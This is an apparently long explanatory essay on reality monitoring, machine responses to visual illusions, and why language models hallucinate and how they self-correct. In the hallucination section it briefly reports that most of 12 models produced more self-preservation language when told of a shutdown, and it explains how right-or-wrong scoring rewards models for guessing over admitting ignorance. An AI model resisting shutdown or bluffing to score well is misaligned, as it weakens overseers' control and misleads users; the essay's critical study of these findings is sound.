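In *Consciousness science as a marketplace of rationalizations*, Mazor doubts that any evidence could settle the question. Experimenters might test whether fish are subject to the slow illusions, which Fleming and Michel predict they are not, but nobody can observe whether a fish has visual experiences. Mazor, who worked with Fleming on the 2024 confidence study, worries that when evidence cannot decide between theories, people will favour the ones that suit them. A theory that fish have no visual experiences suits people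 who eat fish. Mazor cites an experiment in which people credited cows and sheep with less of a mind when they expected to eat meat afterwards than when they expected fruit. He raises the same concern about theories on which only living things can be conscious, because they gained support just as people began to worry about mistreating conscious machines. Mazor accepts that convenient theories can still be true, but his point about testing applies to any theory that covers creatures unable to describe their experiences.

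The most important objection for error correction comes from Herzog and Doerig, whose experiments produced the 450-millisecond result. In *Silver bullets and sensory horizons*, they argue that reality monitoring, planning and deciding when to stop looking can all happen without consciousness. If so, consciousness may have no effects at all, as Huxley thought. The threshold model supports their argument, because adding 0.5 to 0.6 and checking whether the total exceeds 1.0 does not seem to require experience.

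Fleming and Michel replied to their critics in June 2026. They defended the idea that how far an animal can see constrains theories of visual consciousness, and said that it leads to new, testable hypotheses. Such tests could show which animals plan, or how long they take to settle on what they see. The tests would meet Mazor's objection only if researchers had some further reason to link those abilities to experience. They would not answer Herzog and Doerig's objection either, because an animal could pass every test whether or not experience played any part.

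Their objection fails if being conscious is nothing more than having a reality monitor that classifies one's signals as reliable. But then any machine that classified its signals in the same way would also be conscious.

### A program that tells real from generated

Machines that do something similar have existed since 2014, when the computer scientist Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks. In such a network, a generator produces artificial examples, such as pictures of faces. A discriminator receives a mixture of these and real photographs and estimates the chance that each one is real. During training, the discriminator gets better at telling the two apart, while the generator gets better at producing pictures that the discriminator rates as real.

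Suppose a certain kind of picture makes up 6 in every 1,000 photographs and 2 in every 1,000 generated pictures, and the discriminator receives equal numbers of both. Its best estimate for such a picture is a 6 / (6 + 2), or 75%, chance of being real. If the generator learns to produce every kind of picture exactly as often as it occurs among the photographs, the best estimate is always 50%, so the discriminator can only guess.

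Gershman proposed that the brain may learn about the world in a similar way, though he called his discussion "rampantly speculative". Someone standing in a wallpapered bathroom seems to see the wallpaper in detail even at the edge of the visual field, where the eyes pick up very little. They do not seem to see the wallpaper behind their head, although they may be just as certain it is there. Gershman suggests this is because the brain simulates the edge of the scene well enough to pass its discriminator but does not do so for the wall behind them. Like Lau, he suggests that people experience whatever their reality monitor classifies as real.

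If that is all consciousness requires, an ordinary adversarial network should be conscious. Hardly anyone believes that a program for making pictures of faces has experiences, so Lau's supporters need to say what it lacks. They can point out that a typical discriminator judges finished pictures, not its own perceptions. Its estimates are used only to train the network, and engineers usually discard the discriminator once the generator is good enough. It also separates photographs from fakes rather than what is happening now from what is not, so a photograph taken ten years ago counts as real.

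Engineers could remove each of these differences. In the kind of network Gershman discusses, the discriminator already receives an internal description of each picture as well as the picture itself. A robot could use the same circuits to process images from its camera and to simulate its next moves. A discriminator could then identify which signals reflect its present surroundings, and the robot could form beliefs only from those signals and base its plans on those beliefs. Such a robot would do everything that Fleming and Michel say a reality monitor is for.

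Lau's supporters could accept that the robot is conscious on the grounds that the theory explains human experience well, much as chemists who have found that water is H₂O in one lake expect the same in the next. But all the evidence comes from human brains, where the classification always occurs together with everything else brains do, so it cannot show whether the classification is enough for consciousness by itself. Supporters who deny that the robot is conscious would have to add a further condition to the theory, which would be incomplete as it stands.

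Either way, an engineer who wanted a robot to tell its simulations from its surroundings would not have to add conscious experience separately, because the robot would manage without it or it would come with the classification. The same holds for a language model that learns to recognise its own sentences.

### Why no single cue is enough

A robot could mark what is real with a single on-off value, as in Sritriratanarak and Garcia's model, but brains do not seem to have a marker that works in every case. Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) consider the most likely candidates and find exceptions to each.

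Sensory detail is one cue that could distinguish perception from imagination, but it would be reliable only if people never imagined things in fine detail. Some tasks need little detail. To find out whether a couch will fit through a door, a person needs to imagine its shape but not its colour, though they may imagine the colour anyway. Detail is useful for other tasks. Someone who has had food poisoning can more easily avoid similar dishes if they recall exactly how the bad meal looked and tasted.

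The brain might instead keep track of its own effort. Deliberate imagining requires control by higher brain areas, and Johnson and Raye thought that traces of this effort help people recognize which remembered events they only imagined. But some images come to mind without deliberate effort, and people use similar control when they pay attention to something real. If the brain treated every image involving such control as imaginary, people would mistake the real things they were looking at most carefully for imagined ones.

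Each cue is therefore only partial evidence, which a person has to weigh with other evidence. Suppose an image is rich in detail, which is four times as likely if it is real, and came without effort, which is twice as likely if it is real. If the two cues are independent, together they favour reality by 8 to 1. The probability that the image is real is then 89% if the prior odds were even, but less than 1% if they were 1 to 1,000. This may be why, as Dijkstra told Scientific American, a person who imagines a pink elephant very vividly will probably still not think it is real. Her team is now testing how context affects these judgements.

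Dijkstra and colleagues conclude that the brain needs a process that can weigh the cues differently from task to task. They suggest that it may use circuits in the prefrontal cortex that also assess whether visual activity is more than noise. If those circuits also make perceptions conscious, as Lau believes, altering them should change what people experience as well as what they judge to be real. A change in judgement alone would count against his theory. No such test has yet identified the mechanism. In *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, Fleming and Dijkstra discuss recordings from single cells that respond to both seen and imagined objects, and say it is still unknown how the brain tells the two kinds of activity apart.

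## Machines shown visual illusions (2017 to now)

A robot that never confused its simulations with its surroundings could still misjudge what its camera showed. Researchers have tested artificial neural networks for such errors using the visual illusions that psychologists show people. Some networks make human-like mistakes that nobody designed them to make. Others give the textbook answer to a famous illusion even after an experimenter has changed the drawing to make that answer wrong.

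### Rotating snakes

In the rotating snakes illusion, rings of coloured segments on a still page seem to turn. In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) showed the illusion to PredNet, a network that learns to predict the next frame of a video. Each layer of PredNet predicts its own input and passes on only the difference between the prediction and the actual input. The design is based on predictive coding, a theory that the brain works in much the same way.

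The team trained PredNet on about 530,000 frames from cameras that visitors to Disney World had worn on their caps. It then fed the network the same still picture of the snakes 20 times and compared the frames the network predicted would follow. The rings in these frames turned in the direction people report. When one picture contained four rings, some turned clockwise and others anticlockwise, as people see them. PredNet predicted almost no movement for control pictures, which used the same colours and shapes in an order that looks still to people.

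In *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images* (2022), Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues followed this up with 1,500 images and found that the networks separated motion illusions from ordinary photographs and paintings. In *Illusions in Humans and AI* (2025), Yang, Ye and colleagues report that networks trained only to recognise objects in photographs sometimes make errors about brightness and size similar to those people make. They suggest that brains and networks both have to get the most information out of limited input, so they take similar shortcuts, such as exaggerating the contrast at edges. Photographs also contain many of the regularities that human vision has adapted to.

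### Yampolskiy's test for experience

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy went much further, concluding from early results of this kind that even simple AI systems were "rudimentary conscious". In *Detecting Qualia in Natural and Artificial Agents* (2017), he defined a conscious agent as one that can experience at least some illusions. He proposed a test in which an examiner shows the agent an illusion it has never seen before and asks a multiple-choice question about how it looks. If the agent keeps giving the answer humans give, the examiner should become more confident that it has experiences. Yampolskiy based his conclusion about existing systems on several networks that had already produced the Müller-Lyer error.

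Repeating the test rules out lucky guesses but not other explanations. Suppose a system with experiences gives the human answer 90% of the time, and a system guessing between two options does so 50% of the time. Ten human answers in a row then favour experience over guessing by (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or about 357 to 1. But a system without experience might also give the human answer 90% of the time because it had learned the same regularities from its surroundings. In that case, no number of human answers would favour one explanation over the other.

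Even a pocket calculator makes the Müller-Lyer error when it computes the weighted average used earlier to illustrate Helmholtz's theory. Yampolskiy could accept that the calculator is very slightly conscious while doing this, but then "experiencing an illusion" would mean little more than giving a biased output.

He considered the objection that a system might only predict what a human would experience. He replied that if it does so by simulating a human, and the simulation generates experiences, then the whole system has them. This assumes that the simulation generates experiences, which the objector doubts. A system may not even need a simulation if it has learned from text that the line with outward fins looks longer. The test therefore requires illusions that are new to the agent. The rotating snakes were not in PredNet's training data, but it is hard to be sure which illusions are absent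 from the data of a model trained on much of the internet.

### Changing a famous drawing

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Its training data include many famous illusions and explanations of them. If such a model outputs "the lines are equal" for the Müller-Lyer figure, it may have compared the lines, or it may have recognised the figure and repeated what people write about it.

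To test whether a model is using the picture or recalling the illusion, an experimenter can redraw the figure so that one line really is longer, by an obvious amount. A model that still answers "equal" is recalling the illusion. The experimenter also needs a control drawing without fins, because the model might be bad at comparing lengths.

| Source of the answer | Famous drawing (equal lines, fins) | Altered drawing (unequal lines, fins) | Control (unequal lines, no fins) |
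|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate comparison | Equal | Unequal | Unequal |
| How the drawing looks to people | Unequal | Unequal | Unequal |
| Recall of the famous illusion | Equal | Equal | Unequal |
| A habit of saying "equal" | Equal | Equal | Equal |

In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) tested eight models on ten illusions and on altered versions that were no longer illusions. The altered images included Müller-Lyer arrows of very different lengths, and an ordinary duck in place of the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. The three models best at recognising real illusions, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, also labelled most of the altered images as illusions. When the question began with "In the following visual illusion", they labelled all or nearly all of them that way. They also labelled some of the plain control images as illusions. Ullman concluded that the models were probably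 matching images to similar ones from their training, and declined to argue about whether they had subjective experience.

*Grounding Visual Illusions in Language* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) asked whether vision-language models perceive illusions as humans do. In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) objected that earlier studies had not made clear whether they were asking how an image looks or how it really is. They asked both questions about each image and gave people the same task. GPT-4o answered both correctly for 75% of 28 genuine illusions, and Claude 3.5 for 61%. The most common human answers were right on both for 62.5%, because people often misjudged the real colours.

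The models mostly failed on altered versions of the illusions that each had got right. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly on 3 of 21 altered images and Claude 3.5 on none of 17. The most common human answers were correct on all of the altered images tested. In nearly all their errors, the models correctly said that one circle looked bigger but then wrongly said that the two were really the same size.

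Recall explains GPT-4o's errors better than Claude's. On the corresponding controls, which left out the misleading shapes, GPT-4o got both answers right 52% of the time and Claude 12%. Claude apparently had trouble with these comparisons even when nothing in the picture resembled an illusion.

### How much is recall and how much is poor vision

In the largest of these tests, *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes more carefully. They tested 15 models on 27 illusions, altering each drawing at ten strengths and making matching controls without the misleading parts. They asked every question in two opposite forms, such as whether two lines were the same length and whether they were different, and gave credit only if both answers were right. A model that guessed but kept its two answers consistent would score 50%.

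| Model | Famous drawings | Altered drawings | Controls for famous drawings | Controls for altered drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 4% | 97% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 28% | 89% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22% | 14% | 74% | 11% |

GPT-5 scored 92% on the famous drawings and 4% on the altered ones, so it was not guessing, although its average of 48% looks like it. Sun and colleagues compare how far a model's score falls when the illusions are altered with how far it falls when the controls, which lack the misleading parts, are altered. GPT-5's score fell 87 points on the illusions and 44 on the controls, a ratio of 1.97. They attribute the larger fall on the illusions to memory overriding the image. Claude Opus 4.1's score fell about 40 points on both, which they read as memory and vision competing. The small Qwen model did badly on altered drawings with or without the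 misleading parts, which suggests that it could not make out the differences.

Memory cannot fully explain even GPT-5's results, because it missed about half of the differences in the controls. It seems to have answered that there was no difference unless it detected one, and the familiar figure reduced its detection rate from about half to almost zero. People did much better. Sun and colleagues measured how strong an alteration had to be for people to notice it about 95% of the time, and many models kept giving their old answers even when the alteration was much stronger.

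When the models were told to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully, GPT-5's score on illusions of size rose 64 percentage points for the altered drawings but fell 84 for the famous ones. Sun and colleagues take the gain as a sign that GPT-5 can see the differences once it stops relying on memory. But if it had compared the drawings more accurately, it should have kept most of its score on the famous ones. The instruction seems mainly to have lowered its threshold for saying "different". GPT-5 may also have understood the instruction as a request to describe how the drawings look. A person asked to do that would call the famous ones "different" too.

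Experimenters can also use photographs instead of famous drawings. For *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) collected 650 photographs of misleading real scenes and wrote more than 3,000 questions about them. One photograph shows a van with a grey convertible painted on its side, and the question is whether a real convertible is there. Without extended reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 61% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 59%. The team kept only photographs that had misled its own annotators, so the models may not have done worse than people would at first glance.

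Reasoning at length before answering helped the models explain illusions more than it helped them recognize what was actually there. With longer reasoning, one version of Qwen3.6 improved from 50% to 59% on questions about why a scene was misleading, but fell from 63% to 59% on questions about what the scene really contained. When Zhao and colleagues asked only for a description, between about 30% and 60% of the responses, depending on the model, didn't clearly favor either the illusion or the real scene. Most of these responses ignored the misleading part of the picture, so they neither made an error nor corrected one.

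### How it looks and how it is

Eiji Watanabe, who had also led the work on the rotating snakes, conducted the most detailed study of the difference between appearance and fact. For *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026), he drew 300 new images based on 25 illusions. Some were illusions, some had the misleading parts reversed to favour the opposite answer, and some were controls without those parts. He asked two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, about each image in eight ways. Most of the questions were about how the image looked, accompanied by information ranging from a false statement about the lines to the name of the illusion and finally the truth. One was only about the physical fact. He tested each model with extended reasoning on and off, collecting 460,800 answers.

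Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time when asked which line was actually longer. It gave illusory answers again when asked which line looked longer. After being told that the lines were equal, it still gave them in 87% of cases with reasoning and 89% without. The wording of the follow-up question, "Even so, which line looks longer?", may have encouraged it to name a line.

To allow for this, Watanabe looked only at answers that named a side and counted how many named the side people would choose. A model that always answered "top" would score 50%, because reversing the fins moves the illusion to the other line. Sonnet with reasoning scored 85% even after being told the truth, so its answers depended on the picture. By this measure and a similar one for yes-or-no questions, 16 of the 25 illusions affected its answers.

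For other figures, the models relied on recognising a familiar illusion. In the Kanizsa triangle, three discs with wedges cut out of them make people see a triangle that nobody has drawn. When the wedges face outwards, people no longer see the triangle, but the models still reported one at least 90% of the time. They also said that two motion illusions were moving when shown versions altered to remove the effect.

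Sonnet's near-perfect answers about the physical facts are weaker evidence than they seem. In every illusion image, the correct answer was the textbook one, for example that the lines were equal, so a model could have been right every time by recognising the figure and recalling that answer. The study did include real differences of 10%, which Sonnet almost always detected, but only in control images without the misleading parts. The results therefore do not show that newer models would pass the test that GPT-5 failed.

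The models' answers about how the figures look resemble what people say about the Müller-Lyer lines after measuring them. Watanabe notes that the models may process the figures somewhat as people do, or may have learned how people describe them, and that he cannot tell which from his data. He tested models from only one company and did not collect human answers to the same images.

### Drawing a guide line

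People usually get past an illusion by measuring, and researchers have given vision-language models tools that let them do something similar. In 2026 the organisers of the DataCV Challenge asked entrants to improve models' answers about original and altered illusions without retraining the models. The rules for this task allowed entrants to supply visual aids but banned programs that measured the picture and calculated the answer.

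Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, gave Google's Gemini Flash models tools for drawing on an image, cropping it and placing crops side by side. One of their cases is the Hering illusion, in which two straight lines seem to bow because they cross a fan of spokes. In an altered version the lines really do curve. The model works through such an image as follows:

1. It reads the question and classifies it as one about whether a line is straight.
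2. Following its instructions for such questions, it chooses a height in the picture and calls a tool, which draws a perfectly straight horizontal line there.
3. The tool returns a new copy of the picture with the guide on it. The original remains available.
4. The model crops the area that contains both lines, to inspect them more closely.
5. If the line stays level with the guide, the model should answer that it is straight. If the two separate, it should answer that it is not.

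The model put the guide in a suitable place in the vast majority of trials. But at the last step it often answered that the line was straight, even though the picture it had just made showed the line curving away from the guide.

Something similar happened in a second task, where the model could use a tool to sample colours. For two greys, the tool returned the codes 8F8F8F and 909090, which are brightness levels of 143 and 144 on a scale from 0 to 255. The model noted the difference, then called the colours "effectively the same" and gave the wrong answer. Nobody could see so small a difference, and ignoring it is sometimes right. Wang and Wang also found that image compression can give different codes to two patches that began as the same colour, and that the model sometimes took this for a real difference. The model had no consistent rule for how large a difference had to be to count.

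Wang and Wang give no overall score, but the competition's runners-up, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), do in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*. They used Claude Opus 4.6 and changed the pictures before the model received them. For the Ebbinghaus illusion, their program removes the surrounding circles, flips one half of the picture and lays it over the other. If the discs differ in size, a ring appears around the edge, so the model only has to look for a ring.

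A simple version of the system scored 57% on the 630 test images. A version with guide lines and highlighting scored 73%. Tailored instructions and a majority vote over five answers raised this to 90% (99% on original illusions and 82% on altered ones).

Part of that improvement came from people telling the model how to answer. For the Müller-Lyer figure, Zha and colleagues kept the picture unchanged and told the model to say "not equal" only if the difference was dramatic. This instruction sets the model's criterion but gives it no better evidence about the lengths. Visual guides on their own can even make answers worse. When Sun and colleagues added alignment marks or grids to their drawings, 13 of the 15 models did better on the famous versions, but most did worse on the altered ones. Perhaps the marks helped less than Zha and colleagues' changes because the famous figure was still easy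 to recognise.

### A model and a person with a ruler

A carpenter who measures the Müller-Lyer lines and a model that uses a guide correctly both correct their judgement by replacing a misleading comparison with a more reliable one. The lines still look unequal to the carpenter, for reasons at issue in the dispute over Helmholtz and Fodor. Sonnet also kept giving illusory answers about appearance after being told the truth, whatever the reason.

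However, the carpenter is misled by how the lines look, while a model that calls altered lines equal is misled by a statement that is true of a different drawing. The carpenter may also decide without help to measure the lines, whereas the competition entrants decided in advance that the models should check every picture and told them how. These systems therefore show that a machine can check a picture when told to, but not that it would decide to check on its own, which people often fail to do too.

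The model draws a guide, gets a picture of the line curving away from it, and still answers "straight". It has evidence of a mismatch but does not revise its judgement. Conscious people also do this, for example in the bat-and-ball problem. So this kind of failure does not show that the model lacks experience, or that experience would have prevented the failure.

### Whether missing experience explains the failures

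Wang and Wang blame the training data. Nearly all published illusions are genuine, so models are rarely trained on drawings that resemble an illusion but aren't one. Suppose 99% of the Müller-Lyer figures in a model's training data have equal lines, and the picture it is given is 20 times as likely if the lines are unequal as if they are equal. The odds that the lines are unequal are then (1/99) × 20, which makes the probability only 17%. The model will answer "equal" even though it has registered strong evidence that they are unequal. If half of the training figures had unequal lines, the same evidence would make the probability 95%.

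This explanation does not depend on conscious experience, but it is still a hypothesis because the competition did not allow anyone to retrain a model. Researchers could test it by training two copies of a network, one on the usual drawings and one on equal numbers of genuine and altered drawings. If only the first copy failed on new altered drawings, the training data would be the cause.

Wang and Wang also doubt that models have inherited human illusions. They argue that a drawing can mislead people in either direction, whereas the models err only by reporting that the illusion holds. Watanabe's results complicate this argument, because Sonnet's answers about appearance often reversed when he reversed the misleading parts. The models may therefore have both a human-like bias and a memory of the textbook answer, and the question may determine which one affects the reply.

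Someone who thinks that correction requires experience would need to find a machine failure that persists despite better data and better use of evidence. Their case would be stronger if people failed in the same way when they had the information without being aware of it, but succeeded once they were aware of it. GY's difficulty in giving the opposite of his guess partly fits this pattern, but a simple program can do that task.

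Yampolskiy's conclusion would need a different kind of support. It would be relevant if a machine that had never received human descriptions of how things look could distinguish a newly invented illusion's appearance from its actual measurements. That would rule out the possibility that the machine was repeating human descriptions. A sceptic could still say that the machine had two estimates of length, one that allowed for the fins and one that did not, and could report either without experiencing anything.

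## Language models that invent facts and correct themselves (2022 to now)

A language model can produce a false statement even when no misleading picture has prompted it. In 2025 the computer scientist Adam Kalai of OpenAI and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. They asked three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025).

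Language models' habit of inventing facts became familiar to the public after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some researchers think models make these errors because they don't live in the world, while others blame the statistics of training and the way developers grade answers. If the first group is right, better statistics alone will never remove the errors.

### Words that refer only to words

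Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, argue that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, causes them to invent facts. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and relates them to one another by calculating how much each token should influence its representation of the others. It then assigns a probability to every possible next token.

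Ackermann and Emanuilov think a language model's web of tokens resembles human understanding in one respect. Following the philosopher Martin Heidegger, they hold that people understand a hammer through its place among tasks and purposes. But people also live through time, have moods and care what happens to them, and this rules out many absurd ideas before anyone considers them. They argue that the model's web is "flat" because its tokens refer only to other tokens.

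Ackermann and Emanuilov's main example is a request to explain how lessons from Galileo influenced Aristotle's philosophy. A model may respond with a fluent essay, although Aristotle died almost nineteen centuries before Galileo was born. They add that the same model often gives the correct dates when asked for them directly.

This last fact weakens their argument. The model had the relational knowledge it needed and could have exposed the mistake by comparing two dates, but it didn't compare them. People make the same kind of mistake, even after a lifetime of living in the world. In 1981 the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, and most people answered two, though they knew that the ark was Noah's.

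Ackermann and Emanuilov concede that newer models are less likely to write the essay about Galileo. They attribute the improvement to what they call scaffolding, such as further training and tools that look up facts, and predict that hallucinations will return in other forms. They propose tests of this, such as whether a model can keep up a melancholy mood through a long story. But if they attribute every success to scaffolding and every failure to the architecture, no result could count against their view. They would need to say in advance how well a model must do to prove them wrong.

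Their own evidence is thin. It includes seven single answers from GPT-4. In one, a man without an umbrella reaches for sunscreen because heavy rain is forecast. They also told 12 models about a shutdown, and 10 produced more language about self-preservation when the message included a fictional history of reasoning. This shows that context changes what a model writes, but not that lived experience would stop it from writing falsehoods.

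"Grounding" can also mean two things. A system may be grounded because something outside it, such as a camera or a library catalogue, constrains what it asserts, or because it has a life that matters to it. Stating the date of Galileo's birth correctly requires the first kind, which a thermometer also has. Ackermann and Emanuilov themselves accept that artificial substitutes for care, such as built-in drives, might be enough for a machine. If so, their argument is a reason to design machines differently, but it does not show that those machines must have experiences.

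Language models' knowledge does come from experience, since people with experiences wrote the training text. But a model could use that knowledge without having had the experiences itself, just as the imaginary scientist Mary, who has never seen colour, could use books about colour written by people who had.

### Marcus and Barros

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticises language models without appealing to conscious experience. In *Humans versus Machines*, he argues that they cannot tell truth from falsehood, reason reliably or check their own work. They produce true and false statements by the same process, reconstructing the words that are likely in a context. Even with perfect training data, they would still make some errors. He expects a better kind of AI to treat facts as "first-class citizens".

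Each of these complaints is about a missing computation, so another program could in principle supply it. Marcus's argument therefore does not support the view that correction needs experience. It is also easier to test than the argument about lived experience, because a model that reliably found and fixed its own mistakes would refute part of it.

Barros stresses that brains and language models both predict, and both fill gaps when they lack information. Barros also suggests that hallucination may be an inherent feature of intelligence, and that a system that never hallucinated would never infer or invent anything.

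This explains why both people and models might make errors, but not why people often recover from them. Barros accepts that models lack people's internal checks. Models also get less correction from outside. A person who mistakes a bush for a stranger keeps receiving light from the bush, which can correct the mistake. During pretraining, a model predicts each token from real text, but in use it continues from its own earlier output. A mistake in its first sentence then becomes part of the text it uses to predict the second.

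Inference also does not require guessing about everything. A detective can infer who committed one crime and admit to having no idea who committed another. A model that did the same would still generalise from its data but produce fewer false statements.

### How true text can produce false statements

Kalai and colleagues explain machine hallucination as an ordinary statistical error. Developers usually build a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to match the patterns of a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to give useful answers.

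For the first stage, Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with judging whether a statement is true. Suppose a judge receives a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half of them plausible errors. A base model can act as the judge by accepting every statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. They prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − *V*/*E* − δ.

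Here *V* is the number of valid responses to a question and *E* the number of wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, meaning how far its probabilities differ from the frequencies in the text. A question about a birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. If the model misjudges 15% of the mixture and δ is zero, at least 29% of its own statements about birthdays will be wrong.

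The factor of two reflects that producing a date is harder than judging whether a statement is correct. Someone with no information can judge the statements correctly half the time by tossing a coin, but will be wrong almost every time if they have to produce a date.

Many facts follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by finding them in its training text. Kalai and colleagues show that a well-calibrated base model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the fraction of them that appear exactly once in that text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should invent at least about 20% of birthdays. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 birds in a birdwatcher's log belong to species logged only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, the share of facts that appear once in the training text indicates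 how many are missing from it.

Kalai and colleagues therefore agree with Marcus that models would still make these errors if their training text contained no false statements. Real training text causes more errors, because models also repeat the mistakes in it.

Other errors come from a poor method rather than a missing fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three each time. The model receives the word in chunks, such as "D" and "EEP", so it has no direct access to the letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. The extra computation removed this error, but it would not have helped with Kalai's birthday, because reasoning cannot supply a date that the model never learned.

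### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Since a wrong guess scores no worse than "I don't know" on such a test, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

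They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3.

At 60% confidence, a model's expected score for answering is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.2 points, so it should answer. If wrong answers lose no points, answering is worthwhile even at 1% confidence.

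In signal detection terms, the penalty moves the model's criterion for answering but does not improve its sensitivity. In September 2025, alongside the paper, OpenAI published results that illustrate this difference on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns apply the two scoring rules to 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points if errors cost nothing | Points if each error costs 3 |
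|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −201 |

The older model, o4-mini, scores slightly higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini under the usual rule, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Under the stricter rule, both models would have scored higher by leaving every question blank. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on only 46% of the questions it answered, well below the required 75%.

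These figures also show why a single hallucination rate means little. Barros cites an estimate that language models hallucinate in about 37.5% of their responses, but one model can have a high rate on questions about obscure birthdays and a very low rate when it summarises a document. Developers can also lower the rate by making a model refuse more questions.

Penalties work only if the model has some usable measure of how likely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4 had one before reinforcement learning. When the pretrained model gave an option in a multiple-choice question a probability of, say, 70%, that option was right about 70% of the time. After reinforcement learning, its probabilities matched the results less well. Marcus's claim that models don't know the difference between truth and falsehood is therefore too strong if it means that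 nothing in them tracks the difference. It applies better to how models use that information.

### A proof that models must err

Some computer scientists have argued that no model can be free of hallucination. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, describes a proof from *Hallucination is Inevitable*, a 2024 paper by Ziwei Xu and colleagues. They imagine a world where every question has exactly one correct answer, which some program could calculate. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gives a wrong answer to at least one question.

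The proof uses a method called diagonalisation. List the stages of the model's training in order, and list all possible questions in order. Now invent a set of correct answers that differs from the first stage on the first question, from the second stage on the second question, and so on. With three stages and yes-or-no questions, it might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
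|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Stage 2 | No | **No** | Yes |
| Stage 3 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Correct answers | No | Yes | No |

Each stage gets at least one question wrong, and the same method works for lists of any length. Xu and colleagues extend it to show that a model can be wrong about infinitely many questions. Cossio concludes that no model can eliminate its hallucinations by checking its own reasoning, and that people will always need outside safeguards.

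The proof requires only that a program could calculate the model's answers. If the human brain also computes, the proof applies to people as well, and for any such brain there is some set of correct answers that it would fail to match at every stage of its education. The proof also applies to a model combined with a search engine, because the combination is another computer program. So the theorem cannot explain why people recover from errors that models don't, and it gives no reason to think that an outside computer check avoids the limit.

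Penrose could avoid the conclusion about people, since he denies that human understanding is computational. But Kempe's flawed proof shows that mathematicians still make mistakes, and the theorem does not imply that a system it didn't apply to would be conscious.

The theorem also implies little about how often a model will be wrong about actual facts, such as birthdays. It shows that for every model there is some set of correct answers that the model fails to match, but that set is tailored to the model. Its definition of hallucination counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, because it allows only one right answer to each question. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database and a calculator could answer the questions those tools cover and reply "I don't know" to the rest. It would never assert anything false, so it would never hallucinate by their definition. They conclude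 that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

### Asking a model to look again

Several experiments have tested whether a model can correct itself without outside feedback. In October 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues published *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had models answer a question, review the answer for problems and then answer again. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

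A model that reviews its own answers can correct some mistakes and still lower its score if most answers were right to start with. Suppose it gets 95 out of 100 answers right. If it then corrects one of its five mistakes but changes five right answers to wrong ones, its score falls to 91.

Huang's team pointed out that some earlier studies reporting successful self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5's score on the mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. The experimenters were in effect doing the first step of recovery, detecting a mismatch, for the model. That year, Gladys Tyen and colleagues found that models were poor at the second step, locating where a chain of reasoning first went wrong, but could often repair the error once shown where it was.

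These results no longer hold for many kinds of problem, because developers began to train models to correct themselves. In 2024 Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1.5 Flash with reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a model to make rewarded behaviour more likely. They rewarded the model for improving between its first and second attempts at a mathematics problem. Before this training, its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. Afterwards it rose from 60.0% to 64.4%. The model received no feedback between attempts, though the training had relied on known answers.

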